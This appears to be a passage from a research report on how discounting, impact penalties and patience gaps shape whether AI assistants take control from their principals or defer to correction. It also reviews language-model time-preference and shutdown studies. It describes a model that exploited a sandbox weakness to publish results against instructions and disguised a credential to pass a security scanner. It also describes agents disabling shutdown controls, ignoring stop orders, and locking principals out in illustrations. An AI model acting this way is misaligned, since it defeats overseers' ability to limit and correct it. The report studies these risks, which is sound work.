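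In those tests, the agent earned a single reward of 1 for finishing the task. An assistant that earns 1 at every step, like the one in the shutdown calculations, gains more from staying on as γ rises, but the scaled penalty for disabling the switch stays close to λ. To deter such an assistant, λ would have to be about 7 at γ = 0.9 and 97 at γ = 0.99 (own calculation, with the same auxiliary goal). The experiments used λ = 0.67. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so would have ended the episode and its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal.

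Later work made AUP more practical. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for an agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, notes that preserving an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals also discourages it from amassing power or improving itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) points out that the original AUP gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often mistakes occur, and develops a version that adjusts λ as they occur.

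### Whose abilities does AUP protect?

AUP measures what the agent can do, so it protects the principal only where the principal's abilities are linked to the agent's. The table gives four cases constructed for this report.

| Action | Assistant's abilities | Principal's abilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break equipment they both use | Fall | Fall | Yes |
| Disable the off switch | Rise | Fall | Yes |
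| Lock the principal out of an account the assistant already operates | Unchanged | Fall | None |
| Give the principal sole control of that account | Fall | Rise | Yes |

In the last two cases, AUP discourages the assistant from handing over control but not from taking control away. Adding an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the principal can use the account would create only a small penalty for locking the principal out. An assistant pursuing that goal could change the password now and restore access at the next step, so at γ = 0.99 the goal's value would fall only from 100 to 99, giving a penalty of 1. Full rollouts don't help, because the assistant could still restore access however long the principal has been locked out. AUP penalises losses that the assistant can't reverse, but a principal can also lose control because the assistant chooses not to reverse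 a loss that it could.

### What each design gives up

An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players before it proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. MONA can still do better than imitating an expert, and with perfect approval it is optimal. But ordinary training will almost always earn more of the measured reward. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

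AUP prevents some useful changes, even ones that everyone understands. Suppose new software would let the savings assistant compare prices across every bank, raising its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals by half (own illustration). At λ = 0.67, adopting the software incurs a penalty of 0.34, so the assistant adopts it only if its task reward rises by more than that, however much the principal's choices would improve. A better-informed overseer can recover some of the plans lost under MONA, but to recover the changes lost under AUP, the designers would have to lower λ or change the auxiliary goals, which could also weaken the protection for the off switch.

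## When principal and assistant discount the future differently

A MONA assistant gives no weight to the future and relies on an overseer who does, so its designers have chosen the gap in patience. In other cases the gap is unplanned, because people have their own time preferences and an assistant has whatever discount factor suited its training. The assistant can try to make its principal more patient, or act on its own discount factor and leave the principal's alone.

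### Coaching a person who discounts steeply

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) take the first approach in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*. They model an AI health coach for tasks such as physiotherapy, where people put in effort for a long time before they benefit. In their framework, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, the person moves along a chain of states towards a goal, such as a healed shoulder. At each step they either exercise, which is unpleasant but may bring them one state closer, or skip the session and risk losing progress or giving up. They always choose what is best by their own rewards and discount factor, so they skip if that factor is very low.

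The coach can do nothing, make exercising less of a burden (with a badge or cash, for example), or raise the person's discount factor, for example through a guided activity in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. The effect of either intervention lasts one step. The coach earns a reward when the person reaches the goal and loses reward when they give up and each time it intervenes.

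Suppose every session brings the person one step closer, each has a burden of 1, recovery is worth 10 and giving up is worth 0 (own illustration). With k sessions to go, carrying on is worth

10γ^k − (1−γ^k)/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.5, this is positive only if recovery is at most two sessions away. If the coach can raise γ to 0.8, the person will exercise from four sessions away. So the coach can't help at five sessions or more, should intervene at four and three, and can leave the person alone for the last two. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy for a chain always has these three stretches, although any of them may be empty. If each intervention greatly reduces the coach's reward, the coach waits until the person is closer to the goal. An impatient coach would tend to wait too, because the penalty for each intervention is immediate and the main reward comes at the end (own deduction).

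The tests used simulated people, in 200 trials of 15 episodes each. When these people behaved as the model assumes, the coach found a good plan faster than any alternative. A standard method with no model of the person needed hundreds of episodes to do better than chance. The researchers then broke the model's assumptions in twelve ways. Their coach beat the alternatives in nine of the twelve tests when the departures were small, and usually did about as well as the best alternative when they were large. When a person's burden varied a lot from day to day, even a coach that knew everything about them did poorly. The reported results leave out people whom ideal coaching could not have helped, and the researchers have not yet checked the model against real patients.

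### When more patience means more power

In the example, a person with γ = 0.5 who is four sessions from recovery could recover but never will, because their own plan doesn't lead to recovery. A person who abandons every plan longer than two steps can attain few distant goals of any kind. Raising their discount factor lets them attain more of these goals and still lets them quit, so in this respect it increases their power.

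The person may see it differently. At γ = 0.5, the four sessions and the recovery together are worth −1.25 to them, and at γ = 0.8 they are worth 1.14. The coach has led them to accept a plan they would have turned down a moment earlier, and the calculation doesn't determine which discount factor is right to judge by. Nofshin and colleagues rely on the person's stated goal. They write that designers should use the framework only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the AI must not change that goal or manipulate the person.

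This is a sensible rule, but the coach's reward doesn't fully support it. The reward accounts for recovery, giving up and the penalty for intervening, but not for how unpleasant the exercises are. If the exercises turn out to be painful and the person has good reason to stop, the coach still loses reward when the person stops, so it could use its influence over their patience to keep them going. The coach also has no reason to prefer the less intrusive intervention. Raising the person's discount factor is more intrusive than offering cash, because it changes how they judge every offer rather than what they are offered, but when both would work the coach picks the one with the smaller penalty.

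The one-step limit is therefore an important protection, because the person returns to their own discount factor after each session and can use it to judge the coaching. If a coach made a lasting change, the person would no longer have the old preferences that might lead them to object.

### Waiting and spending with two discount factors

The commit-or-wait rule from the section on uncertain goals shows what can go wrong if the assistant acts on its own discount factor. If its guess is 60 per cent likely to be right and instructions are five steps away, the assistant waits only if its γ is above 0.903. The table gives the value of each choice, calculated with the principal's discount factor (own illustration).

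| Assistant's γ | Principal's γ | Assistant's choice | Value of committing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | Waits | 4.00 | 2.96 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | Commits | 12.00 | 15.48 |

In the first row, a patient assistant withholds what its principal wants now, and the principal loses 26 per cent of the value they could have had. In the second row, an impatient assistant spends what its principal would have kept, and the principal loses 22 per cent.

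The two mistakes are about equally large, but the first is easier to correct. If the principal in the first row can tell the assistant after one step to stop waiting and use its guess, committing is still worth 3.40. In the second row, the money is gone before the principal can say anything. An assistant that doesn't know its principal's discount factor therefore has a reason to lean towards waiting, provided it also obeys an order to stop waiting.

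### A bargain that hands the future to the patient side

An assistant whose principals have different discount factors can't match all of them. Suppose it has one hour to divide between two principals at every step, one with a factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.99 (own illustration). A plan is efficient if no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Such a plan maximises a weighted sum of their discounted totals. If the two start with equal weights, the more patient principal's goals count (0.99/0.9)^t = 1.1^t times as much as the other's at step t, which is about 2.6 times at step 10 and 117 times at step 50.

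The shift is slower when the discount factors are closer. With 0.98 and 0.99, the ratio at step 50 is only 1.7. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies MDPs with many such principals. It merges principals with equal factors by adding their rewards, and assumes that no two different factors are extremely close.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows why the weights an assistant gives its principals must change over time. The paper requires the assistant to handle risk coherently, to be indifferent between options whenever all its principals are, and to still prefer its earlier plans when the time comes to carry them out. If the principals' discount factors differ, no rule that depends only on the current state can meet these conditions. The assistant can meet them by multiplying each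 principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step, which requires storing one extra number per principal.

An assistant that resets to its starting weights at every step can end up following the plan it values least. In Pitis's example, an agent wants both to play and to work. Playing earns 0.5 a step with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 a step with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, working from the start is worth 3.00, and playing forever is worth 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same values, so it plays again, and it never starts work.

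Equal starting weights would be a bad deal for the impatient principal, who would get none of the assistant's time after the first step if every hour is equally useful. Suppose instead that each principal starts with a right to half of every hour, and they can trade. The half share is worth 5 to the impatient principal and 50 to the patient one. They could agree that the impatient principal gets all of the assistant's time for seven steps and the patient one gets all of it from then on. This is worth 5.2 to the impatient principal and 93.2 to the patient one, so both gain. Both would also accept a later handover, up to step 68. However well the impatient principal bargains, an efficient agreement eventually gives the patient one all of the assistant's time.

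The impatient principal agreed to this, but at step 50 they still have the same goals and no longer have any say. If they ask for an hour, the assistant must either refuse one of its own principals or make such agreements worthless by giving in. Pitis recognises the general problem that perfect consistency makes the first period's preferences a dictatorship over all later ones. The proposed compromise, historical discounting, mixes some of the original weights back in at every step, so the impatient principal's weight never reaches zero. It settles at 55 per cent of the patient principal's weight with 10 per cent mixed in, and at 10 per cent with 1 per cent mixed in (own calculation, with equal original weights).

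Differences in belief can shift influence in the same way. Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine serving two players efficiently must give more and more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

An assistant with goals of its own could make such a trade. If the principal's discount factor is 0.9 and the assistant's is 0.99, the principal hardly cares who controls the savings account at step 50, while the assistant still cares a lot (own illustration). The assistant could offer a small favour today in exchange for that control, and the principal would accept. The assistant would not have disobeyed any order, but the principal would have given up the ability to correct it later. A patient assistant can therefore gather power with its principal's consent, and the less patient the principal is, the less the assistant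 has to offer.

### Patient households and capital

Economists have studied a similar process in the ownership of wealth. In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980) reached this result in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, using a model where time passes in steps and each household has a fixed discount factor.

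A household keeps saving only if capital returns more than 1/γ − 1 per step, which is 11.1 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 1.0 per cent at γ = 0.99. The return falls as capital builds up. Once it drops below 11.1 per cent, the impatient household starts to live off its savings, while the patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 1.0 per cent. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved Ramsey's conjecture for his original continuous-time model. In that model, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, and the outcome is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement would benefit one household without harming another.

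The result fails under other assumptions. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, less patient people can permanently hold some of the capital because new people keep entering the economy with no assets. The result also assumes that each household's patience is fixed. Hayashi discusses the alternative, in which a household's time preference depends on its circumstances. If households become less patient as they grow richer, several of them can keep their wealth.

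The standard model doesn't let households borrow against future wages, so the impatient ones lose their capital but keep their pay. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* relaxes that rule, so an impatient household can pledge its later wages as well. This is closer to the bargain over the assistant's time, in which the impatient principal gave up every later hour. Designers could similarly protect some of each principal's influence by reserving a share of the assistant's time that nobody can trade away, though this would prevent some trades that both sides want.

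### Principals who reverse their own choices

A principal can also disagree with their earlier self. Suppose they discount hyperbolically, valuing an amount A that is D days away at A/(1+D), and can choose either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12 (own illustration).

| Judged on | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Day 8 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Day 9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Day 10 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

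They prefer the larger amount until day 9 and the smaller one after that, although nothing about the offer has changed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three ways of acting on preferences like these. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later gives 30. With the same hyperbolic curve, the whole plan is worth 1 at the start, but once the person has bought the membership, exercising for the later benefit is worth −1 and they would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to the plan. A naïve person buys the membership and then goes home, which is the worst outcome by their original preferences. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership.

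An assistant that locks in the day-0 choice makes its principal resolute and secures the 100, but it has to refuse the principal's order on day 10. If it keeps both choices open, it defers to that order and the principal ends up with 50. Neither policy is right in every case, because the day-10 order could come from impatience or from a real change in circumstances. Suppose an emergency might make the early payment worth 200 to the principal. The principal's day-0 preferences would then favour leaving the choice open only if the chance of an emergency is above 23 per cent.

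The assistant has better options than a complete lock:

- **A fee.** If taking the early payment costs 17, a principal who is merely impatient waits for the 100, while one in an emergency pays the fee. By the day-0 preferences, this beats a lock whenever an emergency is possible, and beats leaving the choice free if the chance is below 67 per cent.
- **A notice period.** If the principal must request the early payment two days in advance, they decide on day 8, when they still prefer the 100. Nobody has to refuse an order, but the assistant can't help with an emergency that begins on day 9.

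Either arrangement is best justified if the principal asked for it on day 0. If the assistant imposes one without being asked, it is choosing to favor the principal's earlier preferences over their later ones.

The penalty for overruling an assistant can determine who is in charge. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) simulates a machine that tries to steer a person, whose preferences reverse over time, onto the route with the highest undiscounted reward. The person can override the machine but incurs a penalty for doing so. If the penalty is 0.2 or less, they override it whenever they disagree. At intermediate penalties, the machine can get them to accept only a compromise, and at higher ones it gets its own route. The machine greatly improves the person's result, but only when measured by undiscounted reward, a standard the person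 doesn't share.

An assistant may have preferences that reverse over time. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that such an agent can't count on its future self to carry out its present plans. It would then have a reason to restrict its later choices in advance, for example by putting the principal's savings into a contract that nobody can cancel (own illustration). The principal would lose those options as well.

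### Why choices may not reveal patience

An assistant has to learn its principal's time preference before it can respect it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from what they do, often can't identify that preference. Nofshin and colleagues note that one patient may skip physiotherapy because they ignore the future and another because they find it very unpleasant. In the earlier example, a person with γ = 0.5 and a burden of 1 exercises only in the last two sessions before recovery, and so does a person with γ = 0.9 and a burden of 3 (own calculation). A coach that saw only their attendance could not tell them apart, and might try to increase the patience of someone who needed gentler exercises.

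Skalse and Abate prove that an assistant may be unable to infer the right plan from a person's behaviour, even if it knows exactly how the person discounts. They consider people who usually, but not always, take the better action, in tasks that are sure to end. Suppose the assistant learns the person's rewards and then plans with its own exponential discount factor γ. Unless γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, relative to an immediate one, the person's behaviour fits at least two reward functions that call for different plans. This holds in almost every environment, for any true reward function, and with unlimited data. The hyperbolic principal above has a relative weight of 0.5, so an assistant that learned from them and planned with γ = 0.99 could pursue the wrong goals.

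The theorem shows that the data permit such an error, but not how often a learner would make it or how much harm would follow. More varied evidence can also help a learner tell discount rates apart. If both people can choose between 5 today and 10 in three days, the person with γ = 0.5 takes the 5, because the 10 is worth only 1.25 to them. The person with γ = 0.9 values the 10 at 7.29 and waits (own illustration). Even this choice isn't conclusive, since someone who takes the 5 may doubt that the 10 will arrive.

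### Saving for ever

People often choose things for what they lead to. A person may pick vegetables over ice cream to be healthy, even if they dislike vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026; first circulated in 2025) shows what can happen when a learner mistakes such a means for something the person values in itself.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it for the means state succeeds only with a small probability at each step. The means state gives −1 per step, and the agent can stay there or move on to the end state, which gives a large reward M once and returns the agent to the common state. In the savings case, the means state could be money in the account while the principal goes without, and the end state could be the purchase they are saving for (own illustration).

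Suppose M is 20, leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, and the assistant has wrongly learned that the means is worth 1 per step instead of −1. The table shows what the assistant expects once it has reached the means (own calculation).

| γ | Stay at the means for ever | Move on, and repeat the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 20.4 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 40.6 |

At γ = 0.9, the assistant makes the purchase despite its mistake. At γ = 0.99, it holds the money for ever, gathering options that the principal never gets to use, and the principal loses 1 at every step. The change comes at about γ = 0.959, because a more patient assistant gives more weight to the long wait before it could start saving again, and this eventually outweighs the nearby reward of 20.

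Marklund and colleagues work with average reward over an unlimited future, so their agent is fully patient. They prove that however little the learned reward includes of the value of what a state leads to, the agent stays at the means forever, the worst possible outcome for the person, if M is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

The mistake can arise from a common way of training on human choices. The method assumes that people compare short clips of behaviour by the rewards within them, but people also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and people compare enough clips, the learned reward captures only how promising each state is. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes this with the rewards within the clips.

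The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect problems in other settings where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and where an agent can linger in a promising but unrewarding state. Their best evidence is a 2018 Atari experiment in which an agent with a learned reward, playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

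Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value the short exercises could repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would no longer need treatment. The health coach described earlier avoids this problem because its reward depends on recovery itself. A company would presumably notice and correct this behavior, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the system might then learn to value some other intermediate step.

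The same mistake can affect shutdown. If people want a system to switch itself off, it may learn to value the steps leading up to shutdown for their own sake. It would then have a reason to keep running so it could keep taking those steps.

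## Time preference and deference in language-model agents

In most of the models so far, designers choose the agent's discount factor. A language model's patience instead results from its training and can't be read off directly, so some researchers have inferred it from the model's choices between sooner and later payments. Others have counted how often agents take control that nobody gave them or continue after being ordered to stop. No published experiment appears to connect the two kinds of measurement.

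### Choices between payments

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and another amount in one week. The earlier amount falls by one cent per choice, from 20 to 13. Each model identifies the first choice in which it prefers to wait. Its answer implies a discount factor for the three-week gap, on a scale from 0.62 to 0.95.

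The scale can't distinguish a fairly patient respondent from a very patient one. A respondent with a discount factor of 0.95 every three weeks values a payment a year away at 41 per cent of its full amount, but would get the same score as someone who discounts by only 5 per cent a year (own calculation).

Mazyaki and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt to give the model a role or an outlook. When prompted to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini moved across nearly the whole scale. Both also tended to wait when playing a finance minister and to take the early money in a disaster. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time. The abstract mentions a comparison with people, but the paper gives no human figures.

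*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, using a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The answers yield a hyperbolic discount rate k, under which an amount A received in D days is worth A/(1+kD) today. The human figures come from earlier research, and the last column was calculated for this report.

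| Respondent | k | Delay that halves a payment's value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Human control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin-dependent patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

On the questionnaire, the models look far more patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which Qwen3-4B changed its answer. This gave a median k of 0.018, seven times the questionnaire figure and above the human 0.013, so the model was less patient than people on this second test.

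Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B less responsive to the amounts. The model had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions without reasoning, but on only 10 with it. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number from 8 to 12. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that the money would be available immediately. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on required less extra money to wait as the delay grew, which is the reverse of discounting.

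### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the long-term option 94 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 88 per cent. This doesn't require extreme patience, since anyone with an annual discount factor above about 0.84 would wait even for the $100,000 (own calculation).

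Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the long-term option 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent of the time when it was listed first. Its average of 55 per cent therefore mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a moderate preference.

Other prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose that option, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 97 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B without a reasoning mode, chose the ten-year option about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. Even the perfect scores may come from a shortcut, since the Claude models' answers fit a simple rule of choosing the short-term option whenever the deadline is under ten years.

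Attitudes to risk show a related weakness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option or adding a clearly worse one could change the strength of the preference. A consistent ranking is not enough to establish a discount factor, which measures how strong a preference is in terms of how much more a later payment must offer.

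### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also traced the preference within Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where several methods pointed to the middle and upper layers. They then altered the model's internal activity as it responded by adding a vector associated with long-term answers. At layer 22, the best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended text, the model wrote about urgent problems or strategy, depending on the vector's direction. Making the vector larger degraded the writing.

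This suggests that developers could adjust a model's time preference directly. Training may also work, since Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion with high precision. But the steering experiments changed only what the model wrote, and they didn't test whether it would take over an account or refuse an order.

### From answers to actions

The payments in these tests are imaginary, and it is unclear whose preferences a model's answers should express. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model why it had switched at a particular question, its explanation was that it had simulated a likely human response. A model's explanation of itself is weak evidence, but the answer could represent a typical person's preferences, sound financial advice or the user's presumed wishes, and the model might follow none of these when working as an agent.

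The time scales also differ. At Qwen3-4B's questionnaire rate of 0.0025 a day, a reward an hour away keeps 99.99 per cent of its value, and at the human rate it keeps 99.95 per cent (own calculation). Both rates amount to almost perfect patience over a task of a few hours, so the fivefold difference between them would not visibly affect whether an agent saved its principal's money or changed the password.

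Training on tasks can change how an agent acts without changing its answers to questions about money. Rewarding a model for finishing a coding job encourages it to plan as far as the end of the job, but gives it no particular reason to change how it values 20 cents in four weeks.

The length of task that an agent can complete is also distinct from its discount factor, because it depends on skill. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance per step of making a mistake that ruins the job, it finishes 37 per cent of 100-step jobs (own illustration). If better training cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent, with no change in its discount factor. An agent that considers only its next reward can also complete a long job if an overseer approves each step, as in MONA.

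### A long-horizon model that acted against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results on GitHub. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions, and openly stated that this was its purpose.

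OpenAI attributes such behaviour to persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Longer runs gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, including series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

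Persistence in this sense need not come from a high discount factor. Having more attempts could by itself explain part of the change. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of crossing a boundary on each attempt, it will cross it in about 10 per cent of runs with 10 attempts and 87 per cent of runs with 200 (own illustration). Capability matters too, because an earlier model that kept trying for an hour might still have found no way out of the sandbox.

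Training incentives are another possible explanation. A model rewarded only for finishing may learn to push past obstacles while giving no weight to anything after the task. Forgetting could also have contributed, since OpenAI reports that better memory for instructions kept the model aligned through longer runs. The company gives no discount factor and no comparison in which only the horizon changed. The incidents it describes also provide little evidence about long-term power-seeking, because the model used its extra access to pursue the task at hand.

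### Tests of control and correction

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take control without permission. Each of the seven office-style tasks has an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as moving computing credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that will shut down a machine. Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but stressing the importance of success had no comparable effect. All the tasks were short, so the results do not show how a longer horizon would affect the agents' behaviour.

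*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested how seven current models respond to orders to stop, inserted at ten positions in recordings of agents at work. The models could stop, postpone, refuse or check whether the order came from their operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

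A low failure rate does not always indicate deference to the principal. In a version of the test with no way to check orders, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 per cent of genuine orders on command-line tasks, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 false orders that the researchers had planted in files. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of the genuine orders and obeyed one of the false ones.

Biyani and colleagues also compared orders given early in a task with orders given late. On software repairs, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more responses claimed that the task was nearly finished. On command-line tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end.

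How patient the models are cannot be inferred from either pattern. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent (own illustration). At γ = 0.9, the present value of finishing is 0.5 with fifty steps left and 59 with five left, so the agent's reason to ignore an order grows sharply towards the end. At γ = 0.99, the values are 61 and 95, so its reason is strong throughout. Late resistance could therefore come from an impatient agent.

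Other researchers have varied the training horizon, but to improve performance. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The longer limits helped on complex sites that required exploration but made little difference on simpler ones. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K. Agents trained at the shortest horizon gave up too early, and those trained at the longest carried on too long. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and its runs were nearly twice as long. On another, the 16K agent often wrote a working program and then broke it while fixing a minor formatting issue. A patient agent with an accurate view of its task would have stopped, so an agent can learn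 persistence as a habit from long training runs without having a long-term aim.

No published experiment appears to vary the training horizon and measure both unsanctioned control and compliance with correction. The MONA tests with the camera come close to doing this for unsanctioned control, but did not measure whether the agent would obey an order to stop.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

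Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks at several horizons, say 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and then test every copy in identical runs, with the same tools and time, so that none had more opportunities than another. Before the main test, they would need to confirm that training had changed the copies' patience by offering each a choice between a small early reward and a larger late one in a task unrelated to control. They would also need to compare the copies' skill by giving each permission to take the extra access and seeing whether it could.

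Each run would then produce three separate scores:

- **The agent's control.** This score counts the access, credentials and resources that the agent holds beyond what the principal granted, and records whether the principal can take them back.
- **The principal's remaining options.** The researchers would stop the agent, hand the final state to the same stand-in for the principal each time, and count how many goals on a fixed list the stand-in could still reach. A second count with the agent still running would show how far those options depend on its help. The discount factor for delays in reaching the goals would stay fixed while the agent's changed.
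- **The response to correction.** This score records whether the agent stops, changes its goal or returns access after a genuine order, and whether it has made such orders harder to give.

A combined score would hide important differences, such as that of a savings assistant that changes the password but still stops when told to.

The tests would also have to vary how soon control and correction yield reward, because the earlier calculations showed that this timing can reverse the effect of patience. In each version, researchers could raise the penalty for taking control until the agent stopped taking it, then do the same for arranging a review by the principal. The results would show which of these two threshold penalties grows faster with the training horizon, which cannot be derived from the power-seeking theorems.

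Such an experiment would have to be large, because failures are rare in current models. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs at each horizon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level (own calculation). They would also need to train several agents separately for each horizon, because training runs with the same settings can produce agents that behave differently.
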